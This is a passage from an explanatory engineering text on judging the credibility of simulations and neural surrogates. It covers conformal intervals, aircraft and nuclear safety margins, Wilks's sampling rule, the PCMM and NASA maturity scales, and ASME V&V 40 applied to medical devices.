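With 20 calibration cases, the position is 18.9, which rounds up to 19. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore no larger than the 19th calibration error with a probability of at least 19/21, or 90.5%. This result does not depend on the network or the shape of the error distribution, but it requires at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%.

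The 90% coverage is an average over all the cases that might arise. If a tenth of flights are in severe icing, the intervals could contain the true value on every ordinary flight and on none of the icy ones. Dovelos notes that no method can in general guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions.

The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Dovelos calculated 90% conformal intervals for the two reduced-basis networks, using 20 and 24 calibration cases. Inside the training range, the intervals contained the true impedance in 17 of 18 tests and were about as narrow as the checker's. Outside that range, they contained it in none of 14 tests, and the errors were at least nine times the allowance. The intervals could not widen because their width came entirely from the calibration cases, where the networks did well.

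This result shows that an engineer cannot use an interval of this kind to detect that a surrogate is being used outside its domain. However, many of the tests lay far outside the training range. The conductivity ratio ran from 1.7 to 3.75 in training, and some tests used 0.7 or 10. The result therefore does not show how quickly coverage declines just beyond that range.

Conformal intervals did work better than the checker's for the inaccurate Fourier neural operator. Its errors were large but consistent, so conformal intervals 1.8 to 3.6 times as wide as the impedance contained the true value in most tests inside the training range. The checker's intervals were at least 100 times as wide as the impedance. Both kinds of interval are too wide to support a decision about the electrode.

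### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hierarchy | Equations, a stability constant and a small basis | A bound for every prediction, and slower models when it is too large | Each answer is within a tolerance of the full-order model |
| Independent energy checker | A suitable energy principle and two fields that meet its conditions exactly | About a second per prediction in Dovelos's tests | The interval contains the exact solution's value |
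| Bound propagation | The network's weights and limits on its inputs | From under a second to several hours | Limits on the output, or on the error if a stability constant is available |
| Conformal intervals | Calibration cases that resemble the new ones | One reference result per calibration case | Average coverage at the chosen rate |

For a decision about one design, checking the prediction against the equations is the strongest option. The engineer doesn't have to assume that the design resembles the training cases, and can run the full-order model if the bound is too large. This works less well for a control system that must respond in a fraction of a second, because there may be no time to run a slower model. Bound propagation could in principle bound the error beforehand, but with present methods the bounds become too loose for deep networks with varying inputs.

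Conformal intervals are more useful for screening thousands of similar designs, where an occasional miss does little harm. An engineer could use them to narrow the candidates, then check the chosen design against the equations. They are also the only one of these methods that can include model-form error, because they can be calibrated on physical measurements instead of simulations. The interval then covers the full difference between the surrogate and reality, but only on average and only for conditions like those in the tests.

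## Safety factors and margins

An error bound shows how wrong a prediction may be but does not make it more accurate. Finer meshes and better equations reduce the error only up to a point, so the design must allow for the rest. The *margin* is the distance between predicted performance and the point of failure.

If the metal in the bracket example fails at 120 MPa, the surrogate's predicted stress of 94.5 MPa leaves a margin of 25.5 MPa. Of that, 5.5 MPa covers the model's errors, which leaves 20 MPa for anything else, such as a heavier load than expected.

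### The 1.5 factor in aircraft structures

An aircraft's *limit load* is the largest load engineers expect it to meet in service. Its *ultimate load* is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, which the US rule 14 CFR 25.303 normally sets at 1.5. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Certification of Transport Airplane Structure* (1999), guidance since cancelled, sets out the related rules. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and must carry the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. Manufacturers may rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable.

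Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, distinguish this factor from the *margin of safety*, the strength left over once the factor has been applied:

$$\text{margin of safety} = \frac{\text{load the structure can carry}}{1.5 \times \text{limit load}} - 1$$

If the limit load is 100 kN, the safety factor is 1.5 and the structure can carry 165 kN, the margin of safety is 165/150 − 1, or 10%. Engineers often calculate the margin from stresses instead, which gives the same answer only when stress is proportional to load. If stress grew with the square of the load, a 21% margin on stress would be only a 10% margin on load.

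The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 came from flying experience and opinion. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history written for the US Air Force, explain that designers in the 1920s assumed a factor of about 2, but they compared design loads with typical manoeuvres rather than the most violent ones. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in an aircraft designed for 8.5 g, a factor of only 1.09. Engineers later measured tail loads on a fighter at two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low, while another assumed 1.5 and took the same measurements as support for it.

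The Army Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and as a general requirement in 1934. By then, aircraft were flying at two-thirds of their design loads without apparent harm. A popular explanation is that 1.5 was the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength in aluminium. Modlin and Zipay (2014) reject this in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, because the Air Corps was already using the factor for tails when the alloy with that ratio came into use. An older alloy had a ratio of about 1.7.

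### What the factor covers

Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, say the factor should cover loads above the limit load, excessive bending under those loads, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. They insist that it does not cover errors in the analysis or the computer model, poor design, manufacturing mistakes, or variation in material strength. Engineers allow for variation in material strength separately, by using strength values that meet a statistical standard.

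Earlier engineers were less strict about which uncertainties the safety factor covered. Muller and Schmid quote a defence of the factor from 1939, when the head of the Air Corps's structures branch was considering lowering it, that linked it to many uncertainties, including inaccurate stress analysis.

A structure has a single reserve of strength to cover both modelling errors and excess loads, so a model that underestimates stress leaves less of it for the loads. If the true stress is 20% higher than the model predicts, a part designed to fail at 1.5 times the limit load will fail at 1.25 times, which halves the protection against a violent gust. Larsen and Raju recommend keeping some margin of safety on top of the factor to allow for the limitations of the analysis.

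Spacecraft engineers also multiply their predicted loads by a separate uncertainty factor, usually at least 1.5 in the first round of calculations. They lower it as the model matures, and can drop it once they have built the structure, verified the model and settled the forces acting on it. Larsen and Raju call this practice empirical and arbitrary, and warn that it adds mass that engineers may never manage to remove. Engineers can instead vary the uncertain properties, for example by shifting vibration frequencies 15% either way, and design for the worst result. This adds mass only to the parts that are sensitive to the change.

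Loads above the design limit are rare, but they do occur. Zipay and colleagues list a BOAC Boeing 707 that broke up in 1966 in a gust considerably above its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 survived a fall of about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5 g. Heavy airliners typically have a limit of 2.5 g, so the safety factor of 1.5 accounts for only 3.75 g. The additional strength presumably came from other reserves, such as parts stronger than the minimum or a weight below the maximum.

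Lowering the safety factor saves less weight than one might expect. Modlin and Zipay estimate, from aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, that lowering it to 1.4 would reduce structural weight by 4% and lowering it to 1.25 would reduce it by 10.5%.

### Pessimistic assumptions and best estimates in nuclear licensing

Nuclear engineers often put the margin inside the calculation. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the emergency system must cool the fuel before its metal cladding overheats. The U.S. regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).

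An applicant can meet this limit by following Appendix K of the regulations, which prescribes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, the applicant normally assumes that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that radioactive decay produces 20% more heat than a 1971 standard predicts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) amended the rule to also allow an approach called *best estimate plus uncertainty*. The applicant uses a realistic model, compares it with experiments, estimates the uncertainty in the result, and shows "a high level of probability" that the temperature stays within the limit.

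Suppose a realistic calculation gives 1,600 °F, and five independent inputs each contribute an uncertainty with a standard deviation of 50 °F. Setting every input to its 95th percentile adds about 82 °F for each, giving 2,011 °F. But all five are very unlikely to be that bad at once. If their effects add up and follow normal distributions, the 95th percentile of the temperature is only 1,784 °F, and the temperature would exceed 2,011 °F in about one case in 8,500.

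The best estimate gives the operator another 227 °F of margin, but it depends on the standard deviations being right. If they were actually 100 °F, the true 95th percentile would be 1,968 °F, which is 184 °F above the best estimate but still below the pessimistic figure.

Engineers sometimes find errors in a model after the regulator has accepted it. The operator must then estimate the effect on the cladding temperature and report the error within 30 days if the effect exceeds 50 °F. The effects of multiple errors are added as absolute values, so one error that raises the temperature by 30 °F and another that lowers it by 30 °F add up to 60 °F and require a report.

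Under draft guidance for a US rule proposed in July 2026, engineers would keep the traditional conservative methods for accidents whose initiating events are expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. For rarer initiating events, down to one in a million reactor-years, they would use best estimates and evaluate the key uncertainties. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports reducing "excessive conservatism" where justified, but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities.

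### Wilks's 59 runs

For a best estimate, engineers have to find the 95th percentile of the temperature with a model that may take hours per run. They often use a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They draw all the uncertain inputs at random from their distributions, run the model, and repeat this $n$ times.

1. By definition, each run has a probability of 0.95 of falling below the 95th percentile.
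2. The runs are independent, so the probability that all $n$ fall below it is $0.95^n$.
3. Otherwise at least one run lies above it, and so the largest does too. The probability of this is $1 - 0.95^n$.
4. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at least 0.95:

$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

Fifty-nine runs are enough for a 95/95 statement, which gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases fall at or below a limit. The chance that every run falls below the 95th percentile is 5.10% with 58 runs and 4.85% with 59. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is 2,050 °F, the engineer can use 2,050 °F as the 95/95 limit. The required number of runs does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the distribution. Covering 99% of cases with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

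The largest result from 59 runs is usually well above the 95th percentile. On average, 98.3% of possible results lie below it. With 93 runs, engineers may use the second-largest result with the same confidence, and it is usually a little lower and varies less.

The guarantee applies to one set of runs, chosen in advance. If an engineer repeats the runs after an unfavorable result, each new set has nearly a 5% chance that its maximum will fall below the 95th percentile, so the chance of this happening in at least one of ten sets is 39%. Confidence also falls when the guarantee must cover several outputs at once. The reactor rule also limits oxidation and hydrogen production, and with 59 runs the confidence that all three maxima reach their 95th percentiles could be as low as 85%.

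The formula also assumes that the model and its input distributions are correct. If the model's predictions are always 100 °F too low, the results of all 59 runs will be too, unless the engineer has included that error among the uncertain inputs. With a surrogate, the engineer could do thousands of runs and estimate the percentile more precisely, but would have to add the surrogate's error to the result. Since 59 runs of the full-order model are often feasible, a surrogate may not be worth the extra error.

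### Quantification of margins and uncertainties

The United States stopped explosive testing of nuclear weapons in 1992, and its weapons laboratories came to rely more on simulation. They developed *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU), which compares the margin $M$ with the uncertainty $U$ using the ratio $M/U$.

Suppose a component fails at 300 °C and a surrogate predicts that it will reach 240 °C, so the margin is 60 °C. The engineer allows 20 °C for model-form error, 5 °C for numerical error and 10 °C for surrogate error. These add up to 35 °C, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 60/35, or about 1.7. If the component has to work outside the validation domain and the uncertainty doubles, the ratio falls to 0.86 and the case fails, even though the predicted temperature is the same.

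| How the engineer counts the uncertainty | $U$ (°C) | $M/U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three errors | 35 | 1.7 |
| Double the total, outside the validation domain | 70 | 0.86 |
| Combine the three as independent errors (root of the sum of squares) | 23 | 2.6 |
| Add the three errors, plus 15 °C for doubt about the failure temperature | 50 | 1.2 |

As the table shows, the ratio depends heavily on how the engineer defines the uncertainty, and the confidence level matters too. If the errors follow a normal distribution and 35 °C is one standard deviation, a ratio of 1.7 means a 4% chance of failure. If 35 °C is two standard deviations, the chance is 0.03%. *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability* (Pilch, 2006), a Sandia presentation, ranks the ways of establishing a margin. Judgment alone comes lowest, followed by bounding calculations with informal "what if" checks, then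 formally quantified margins and uncertainties. The highest level also requires an explicit statement of confidence.

QMU shows where better evidence would help most. Halving the surrogate error would raise the ratio in this example from 1.7 to 2.0, but halving the model-form error would raise it to 2.4.

### Objections to inherited factors, and the reply

A factor based on experience may not suit a new kind of design. Modlin and Zipay trace NASA's factor of 1.4 to a study of the booster for the X-20, a planned space plane. Its engineers paired the factor of 1.4 against breaking with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation, because they were uncertain about large pressure vessels in flight. NASA's spaceflight programmes later accepted the 1.4 with a deformation factor of 1.0, which removed the reserve between the limit load and the start of permanent deformation. The Advisory Committee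 on Reactor Safeguards has a similar concern about new reactors with unfamiliar coolants and passive safety systems, since existing safety requirements came from experience with water-cooled plants. Neural surrogates have no service record like that of aircraft structures, so the history of the 1.5 factor is not evidence that it would cover their errors.

Stacking cautious assumptions also hides which error matters most. An engineer who sees only the 2,011 °F from the reactor example cannot tell whether the five inputs contribute equally or one dominates. Building codes partly address this by using separate factors for different loads and for strength. In one combination from Larsen and Raju, engineers multiply the building's own weight by 1.2 and the less predictable load from people and furniture by 1.6, then count only 90% of a steel beam's calculated bending strength. A beam carrying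 70 kN of fixed weight and 30 kN of variable load must have a calculated strength of 147 kN. With 30 kN fixed and 70 kN variable, it needs 164 kN, whereas a single factor would require the same strength in both cases.

An assumption can also be conservative for one output and optimistic for another. In a reactor accident, assuming a low pressure in the containment building is conservative for the fuel, because water then refloods the core more slowly. The same assumption is optimistic for judging whether the building will hold. A model may also be conservative only under some conditions. Crater's reputation for being conservative, for example, came from tests with small pieces of debris.

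Defenders of fixed factors reply that calculated uncertainties include only the errors that someone thought to list. Muller and Schmid considered replacing the factor with reliability calculations and concluded that some factor would still be necessary because it covers many contingencies. This is a good reason to keep a fixed factor even when engineers have quantified every error they know about. Zipay and colleagues would call it luck if the factor absorbed a manufacturing mistake, and engineers should not plan on it, but the extra strength still benefits passengers on an aircraft with an undiscovered flaw.

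A safety factor protects only against errors up to its own size. The calculation for the Sleipner A platform underestimated the shear force in the walls by about 43%, so the true force was roughly 1.75 times the calculated one. A factor of 1.5 on that force would not have covered the error, even if the walls had been as strong as the design rules predicted.

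## Scoring the maturity of a simulation

A ratio of margin to uncertainty does not show how the uncertainty was estimated. The 35 °C behind the ratio of 1.7, for the component that fails at 300 °C, could come from years of tests or from an engineer's guess. In 2007, Sandia National Laboratories published the *Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (PCMM), a way of scoring the evidence behind a simulation. Oberkampf and colleagues, who wrote it, had heard people defend simulations by saying that the physics was more detailed than a rival's or that the scientist was exceptionally good, but they thought neither was enough for a decision with serious consequences.

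### Six elements and four levels

An assessor gives the simulation a separate score from 0 to 3 for each of six elements:

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Little or no detail | Major components | Major and some minor components | Everything as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics | Fully empirical or unknown | Partly physical, with calibration on related systems | Physical for all important processes, with significant calibration | Fully physical, with little calibration |
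| Code verification | Minimal testing | Regular software tests and a few benchmarks | Observed order of accuracy for some algorithms | Observed order for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Rough idea of the numerical error | Error estimates, small for some outputs | Error estimates, small for all important outputs |
| Validation | Few or no experiments | Experiments of limited relevance or unknown accuracy | Experiments for some key outputs | Relevant, well-measured experiments for all important outputs |
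| Uncertainty and sensitivity | One fixed value for each input | Varied inputs, with random variation and lack of knowledge mixed together | The two kinds kept separate | Comprehensive treatment, including doubt about the equations |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. A team that meets half of the requirements for level 2 can receive 1.5. Level 0 may be good enough for an early scoping study, while level 3 is meant for certification that relies mainly on simulation.

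Level 3 also requires an independent review, for example by the customer or people outside the organisation. For level 2, Oberkampf and colleagues specify external reviewers in their summary but accept an informal or internal review in the detailed descriptions. They want people who know the work well to fill in the table, and on some projects the manager may know enough to fill in all of it. This makes the scores better informed but also lets people overrate their own project. Oberkampf and colleagues warn against recording a level merely because it would "look good" in a programme review.

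Their worked example has the scores [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0], in the order of the table. The team has represented the major components and has physical equations for every important process, though these need calibration. It tests its software regularly, but nobody has estimated the numerical error in the results. The experiments have limited relevance, and every run used a single value for each input.

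Suppose the team now runs the model many times with different weld strengths and finds that they have a large effect. The last score rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision maker now knows about a hidden uncertainty, which may weaken the case for the component even though the score has improved. For example, if the component must carry 100 kN and the single run predicted a strength of 130 kN, the new runs might range from 95 to 150 kN.

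### Rules for using the scores

Oberkampf and colleagues cap the scores for validation and uncertainty at two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. In the example, solution verification is at 0, so neither validation nor uncertainty can score above 2, however good the experiments are. This enforces the usual order of verification before validation.

The cap is lenient. The scale ends at 3, so the cap has no effect once both verification scores reach 1. A simulation whose numerical error nobody has examined can still score 2 for validation, a level that Oberkampf and colleagues consider commonly appropriate for final design support on high-consequence systems.

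Assessors score the simulation, then compare the scores with the project's requirements. In the example, the project requires [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. The simulation meets the requirements for physics and code verification. It falls one level short on geometry and validation, two on solution verification and three on uncertainty. Oberkampf and colleagues separate the two steps because requirements change with the budget, the schedule and the decision maker's attitude to risk. If the score depended on the requirements, a team could raise it by lowering them.

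They also recommend against merging the six scores into one, and compare averaging them to judging a chain by the average strength of its links. Managers will often want a single number anyway, so anyone who merges the scores should report the minimum, average and maximum together. For a system with four subsystems, they reduce 24 scores to [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The zero is a warning, but readers can't tell from the summary that there are three zeros, two of them for verification.

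The physics element is hard to score for surrogates. A fully empirical model, meaning a statistical fit to experimental data with no basis in physical principles, scores 0, and Oberkampf and colleagues say that nobody should use one beyond the range of its calibration data. A polynomial or neural network fitted to simulation runs differs slightly from this definition because its data come from physical equations. But the fitted formula contains none of those equations and has no physical basis for extrapolation, so an assessor would have good reason to give it 0 too. A reduced-order model still solves the original equations and could keep the full-order model's physics score.

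### Sandia's revisions and NASA's scale

Sandia revised the PCMM several times. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reports that the second version described the elements in more detail and the third required assessors to judge the quality of the evidence. Assessments still differed considerably in approach and rigour, and seemed to have little effect on decisions.

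The fourth version has nine elements. Hills and colleagues split validation into two elements, one for components and one for the hierarchy of tests above them, and moved physics fidelity into both. They added three more, for the experimental data used in calibration, the experimental data used in validation, and how completely the customer has specified what the simulation must do.

Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau have come to see the PCMM more as a tool for planning and communication than for assessment (*UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*). In their example, a team predicting how metal fails under impact set a target of 2 for every element and fell short on solution verification and validation. The people involved then had to agree on a plan to close the gaps or accept a lower target. Limited money and time often make the lower target more likely,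 which is a good reason to record the original one.

NASA developed its own scale after the loss of Columbia. The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B, has levels from 0 to 4 and replaces a single assessment with two. Engineers score the model on five factors when they finish building it: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and management of the work. They score each set of results on six more, including the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty and how closely the new use resembles earlier ones. The standard gives no partial credit and advises against combining factors. The accompanying handbook now includes guidance on applying the standard to AI models (NASA, 2026).

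The factor for similarity of use has no direct equivalent among the PCMM's six elements, and it addresses what went wrong with Crater. A score of 4 requires a use that is inside the validation domain and nearly identical to earlier uses, and even a score of 2 requires a use within the model's limits. The Columbia analysis used Crater far outside its tested range, so it could have scored at most 1, even if every other factor had been excellent.

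NASA's validation factor also differs from the PCMM's in that it partly reflects accuracy. In the PCMM, a model that is wrong by 40% could score 3 for validation if engineers had measured that error carefully in relevant tests. NASA requires a "favorable" comparison for any score above 1, but the project must define what counts as favorable, so the same model may score differently on two projects. The minimum condition is also weak, because the uncertainty intervals of the simulation and the measurement need only overlap. A prediction of 109 ± 5 would meet it against a measurement of 100 ± 5.

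Engineers may validate a surrogate against a more accurate model instead of an experiment if that model meets the conditions for the level they want. The surrogate therefore cannot score higher on validation than the more accurate model, and its own error adds to that model's error.

### A neural surrogate for an airfoil

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, tried to assess a neural surrogate by these standards. The NACA 0012 is a symmetrical wing section with plenty of published wind tunnel data. They simulated the air around it at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and trained a small network to predict the lift and drag coefficients from the Reynolds number and the wing's angle. They kept to angles between −10° and 10° because the flow starts to separate from the wing at steeper angles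 and some simulations there did not converge.

*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (2024), a set of slides on the same study, adapts the PCMM for machine learning, following a proposal by Acquesta. "Geometry" becomes how well the data represent the cases of interest, and "physics" becomes which physical behaviour the training must preserve. This avoids an automatic 0 for physics but changes what the score means. Kirsch and colleagues used the elements as a checklist and published no scores for them.

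Their measurements are more informative. In cross-validation, the network reproduced the simulations closely, with a root-mean-square error of 0.00057 for lift and 0.00022 for drag. Its error against the wind-tunnel data was much larger, though below 20% over most of the range of angles. The main exception was lift near 0°, where lift is close to zero and even a small error is a large percentage of it. The network's error closely followed the simulation's across the range, so the network had inherited most of it. At some angles the network was closer to the experiment than the simulation was.

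To judge whether these errors were real, Kirsch and colleagues used the validation uncertainty from V&V 20 with an added term for the surrogate. They treated its four terms as follows:

- **Numerical uncertainty:** They calculated the grid convergence index from meshes of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million cells. It was generally below 0.001 for drag and 0.01 for lift.
- **Input uncertainty:** They left this out for lack of time and resources, and acknowledge that it could be significant.
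- **Experimental uncertainty:** The wind tunnel report gave none, so they used its remark that repeated measurements at almost the same angle differed by at most 0.0002 in drag and 0.004 in the force perpendicular to the wing.
- **Surrogate uncertainty:** They trained the network 100 times, which gave three to seven predictions at each angle, and took the difference between the largest and the average.

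In most cases the comparison error was larger than this combined uncertainty, which is evidence of a real error in the model. But the uncertainty is probably too small, because repeating the measurements or the training does not reveal an error common to every repeat, such as one that all the networks learned from the same simulations. The experimental set-up also affected the results. The experimenters had stuck grit to the wing to make the flow turbulent, and wrapping it around the front edge reduced the maximum lift-to-drag ratio by 20% to 30%.

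Kirsch and colleagues also tested the network at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had run no simulations, and it was about as accurate as at the other three Reynolds numbers. This supports interpolation between 2 and 6 million, but they did not test the network outside its training range. The study would score well below 3 for uncertainty under the original PCMM descriptions because it did not vary the uncertain inputs. Better training would do little to improve this surrogate's agreement with the wind tunnel. Kirsch and colleagues suggest correcting the predictions for the known bias and studying the inputs to the simulation.

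### Does a high score mean an accurate prediction?

Oberkampf and colleagues found that users often took a rising score to mean that the predictions had become more accurate. They say that accuracy commonly improves as scores rise, but does not have to. The upper levels for solution verification do require small numerical errors, but the equations may still be wrong.

Barna Szabó, of the simulation software company Engineering Software Research and Development, takes the objection further, arguing that the ASME and NASA standards concern credibility, which depends on whether engineers carried out the right activities. But a decision maker needs reliability, which depends on how accurate a particular prediction is. If a spacecraft project needs every margin of safety to be accurate to within 3%, a chart of scores from 0 to 4 cannot show whether they are. Szabó fears that complying with the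 standards creates an "illusion of trustworthiness".

Szabó instead wants engineers to estimate the numerical error in each quantity of interest and use a model only within the range of its calibration data. In a 2024 paper with Actis, Szabó calls a modelling project "progressive" if that range is growing, "stagnant" if it is not, and "improper" if the formulation is inconsistent or the method cannot control numerical error. These criteria are useful, but Szabó's claim that the large majority of projects are improper is sweeping.

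The objection is right about the charts but too broad when applied to the standards. V&V 20 produces a range for the model error in a specific quantity, and NASA's upper levels for uncertainty require numerical estimates. A project that reports only its scores leaves out these figures, which would answer Szabó's question.

*Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, proposes an alternative to the scale that NASA adopted. It concerns decisions for which there are no measurements of the real system in its real environment, since such measurements would make the simulation unnecessary. The actual error is therefore unknown at the time of the decision, and the decision maker has to judge the methods that produced the estimate. The researchers accept that a low-scoring result will sometimes be closer to the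 truth than a high-scoring one, but they expect this to be rare with a well-chosen scale. Testing this premise would require a large set of scored simulations whose predictions engineers later checked against reality.

Blattnig and colleagues would give the decision maker both the prediction with its uncertainty and a separate score for the rigour of the work. Their example is a result of "4.0 ± 0.1 with 95% confidence", whose credibility cannot be judged from the numbers alone. If the team never refined its mesh and tested only a distantly related system, the ±0.1 is a guess. Rigorous work makes the ±0.1 more trustworthy, but the decision maker still has to check whether an error of that size is acceptable.

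## How standards bodies and regulators decide what a model may be used for

The acceptable error depends on the decision the model supports. A model that helps engineers choose which part to test can be less accurate than one that replaces the test. ASME and several regulators have developed procedures for deciding how much evidence a model needs for a particular use.

### The ASME standards

ASME's first guide covered only solid mechanics. By March 2026, ASME listed eleven documents in seven groups:

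| Document | Purpose |
|---|---|
| VVUQ 1 | Defines the terms |
| VVUQ 10 | Covers verification and validation in solid mechanics, with a worked example (10.1) and a guide to uncertainty (10.2) |
| VVUQ 20 | Estimates the model error for one quantity under one tested condition in fluid flow or heat transfer; 20.1 combines many such comparisons |
| VVUQ 30.1 | Explains how to apply results from small test rigs to nuclear plants |
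| VVUQ 40 | Helps decide how much evidence a medical-device model needs, with a worked example (40.1) |
| VVUQ 50.1 | Follows a manufacturing model from its first requirements through development, deployment, use and maintenance to retirement |
| VVUQ 60.1 | Provides a questionnaire for choosing simulation software |

ASME describes all of these documents as guidance. Following them does not certify a model, and an engineer still has to persuade a regulator or customer to accept it. VVUQ 60.1 covers software based on experimental data or on theory, but choosing suitable software does not show that a model built with it is accurate. The maintenance stage in VVUQ 50.1 matters for surrogates because retraining a network produces a new model that may fail where the old one passed.

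VVUQ 10 and 20 help engineers produce evidence, and VVUQ 40 helps them decide how much is enough. VVUQ 40 was published in 2018 as V&V 40 and is still usually called that.

### How V&V 40 sets the amount of evidence

Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe the method, which has six main steps:

1. State the question of interest, a specific question about the real device.
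2. Write the context of use, including what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the *model risk*. This combines *model influence*, how much the answer depends on the model, with *decision consequence*, how much harm a wrong answer could do.
4. Set a goal for each of 13 *credibility factors*, such as the number of samples in the validation tests. The lowest level for that factor is a single sample, the next is several, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. A riskier model needs higher goals.
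5. Carry out the verification and validation, and check how closely the validation conditions match the context of use.
6. Judge whether the evidence is adequate.

The two parts of model risk, model influence and decision consequence, are easy to confuse. Only influence depends on the model's role. Pathmanathan explains that decision consequence does not depend on the model at all. If an implant breaks in a patient, the injury is the same whether the wrong answer came from a simulation or a laboratory test.

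The fifth step has to cover outputs as well as inputs. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around an artificial hip. Engineers might validate it by measuring strain on a synthetic bone in a laboratory, but patients have different bones and move in different ways. The quantity of interest also changes, from strain to the growth or loss of living bone. Good agreement in the laboratory therefore leaves a large part of the prediction untested.

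Two reviewers could disagree about the same model, because no formula produces the final judgment and a manufacturer that misses a goal can still argue that its evidence is adequate. But the method makes it harder to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results. The FDA recommends that manufacturers justify their plan and discuss it with the agency before carrying it out.

### Choosing which knee implant to test

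The tibial tray is the metal plate that sits on top of the shin bone in an artificial knee. It must survive years of walking without cracking, so manufacturers test it by clamping one side and repeatedly pushing down on the other. Trays come in many sizes, and testing them all takes a lot of time and money. VVUQ 40.1 (ASME, 2026) applies V&V 40 to a model that simulates this test and identifies the worst-case size, which engineers then test physically.

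NAFEMS's *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (2020), an earlier presentation of the example, limits the model to predicting the peak stress in each size and leaves the physical test to determine whether the tray resists fatigue. The model has to rank the sizes correctly, or at least identify the weakest, but it does not have to predict how many steps a tray will survive.

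ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of Metallic Orthopaedic Total Knee Tibial Components* (2019) describes a similar calculation. It reports that, in one laboratory, the simulated stress was 6.8% below the measured stress at one point on a tray and 3.1% above it at another. The standard advises engineers to consider these differences when choosing the worst-case size.

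Suppose the model predicts peak stresses of 300, 290 and 250 MPa for three sizes. If the error for each size could fall anywhere between those two values, the true stress could be as low as 291 MPa in the first and as high as 311 MPa in the second, so the engineer should test both. The third could reach only 268 MPa, so it can't have the highest stress. If the percentage error were the same for every size, the model's ranking would be correct and one test would be enough, but the engineer would need evidence that the error was the same. Two measurements in one laboratory are too few to establish limits on the error.

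A physical test reduces the model's influence less than it may seem, because it checks only the strength of the chosen tray, not whether the engineers chose the right one. If the model leads them to test the wrong size, that tray may pass while a weaker one goes on sale untested.

### One model with two contexts of use

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied V&V 40 twice to a model that predicts how titanium plates, which surgeons use to hold broken ribs together, bend in a standard laboratory test. In the first use, the model was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken the plate. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates that had new curves. Park and Lee rated the decision consequence as medium in both cases, but the model's influence as high in the first and medium in the second.

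The model's results were within 5% of the bending test results. It predicted that the extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%, but Park and Lee did not test a plate with extra holes. A predicted change this small is reliable only if the model's error is nearly the same for both designs. That is plausible for such similar plates, and Park and Lee acknowledge that a physical test would complement the prediction.

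Their grades also show how much judgment the method allows. For the riskier use, they aimed for at least the second level on three-level scales and the third on four-level ones. Yet they accepted the lowest level for both the number and range of test conditions because they had examined only one condition. They checked that the results settled as the mesh became finer, but did not estimate the remaining error. They limited their conclusions to this family of titanium plates in this bending test, and said that any other use would need more evidence.

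### Medical devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance builds on V&V 40, which implicitly assumes that engineers can validate a model with controlled laboratory tests. That is often impossible for a model of a patient, so the FDA also considers other evidence, such as animal or clinical data. A manufacturer that simulates a group of patients can compare the results with statistics from a real population, even without validating each patient's model.

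The FDA decides case by case when a physical test is compulsory and how much credibility a submission needs; the guidance sets no general rule for either. The FDA recommends that every submission include evidence about the code, the numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour. Pathmanathan outlines the report that should accompany the results, which covers the goals, levels achieved, methods and results for each kind of evidence and has a separate section on limitations. A reader should be able to tell from this report which uses the evidence supports.

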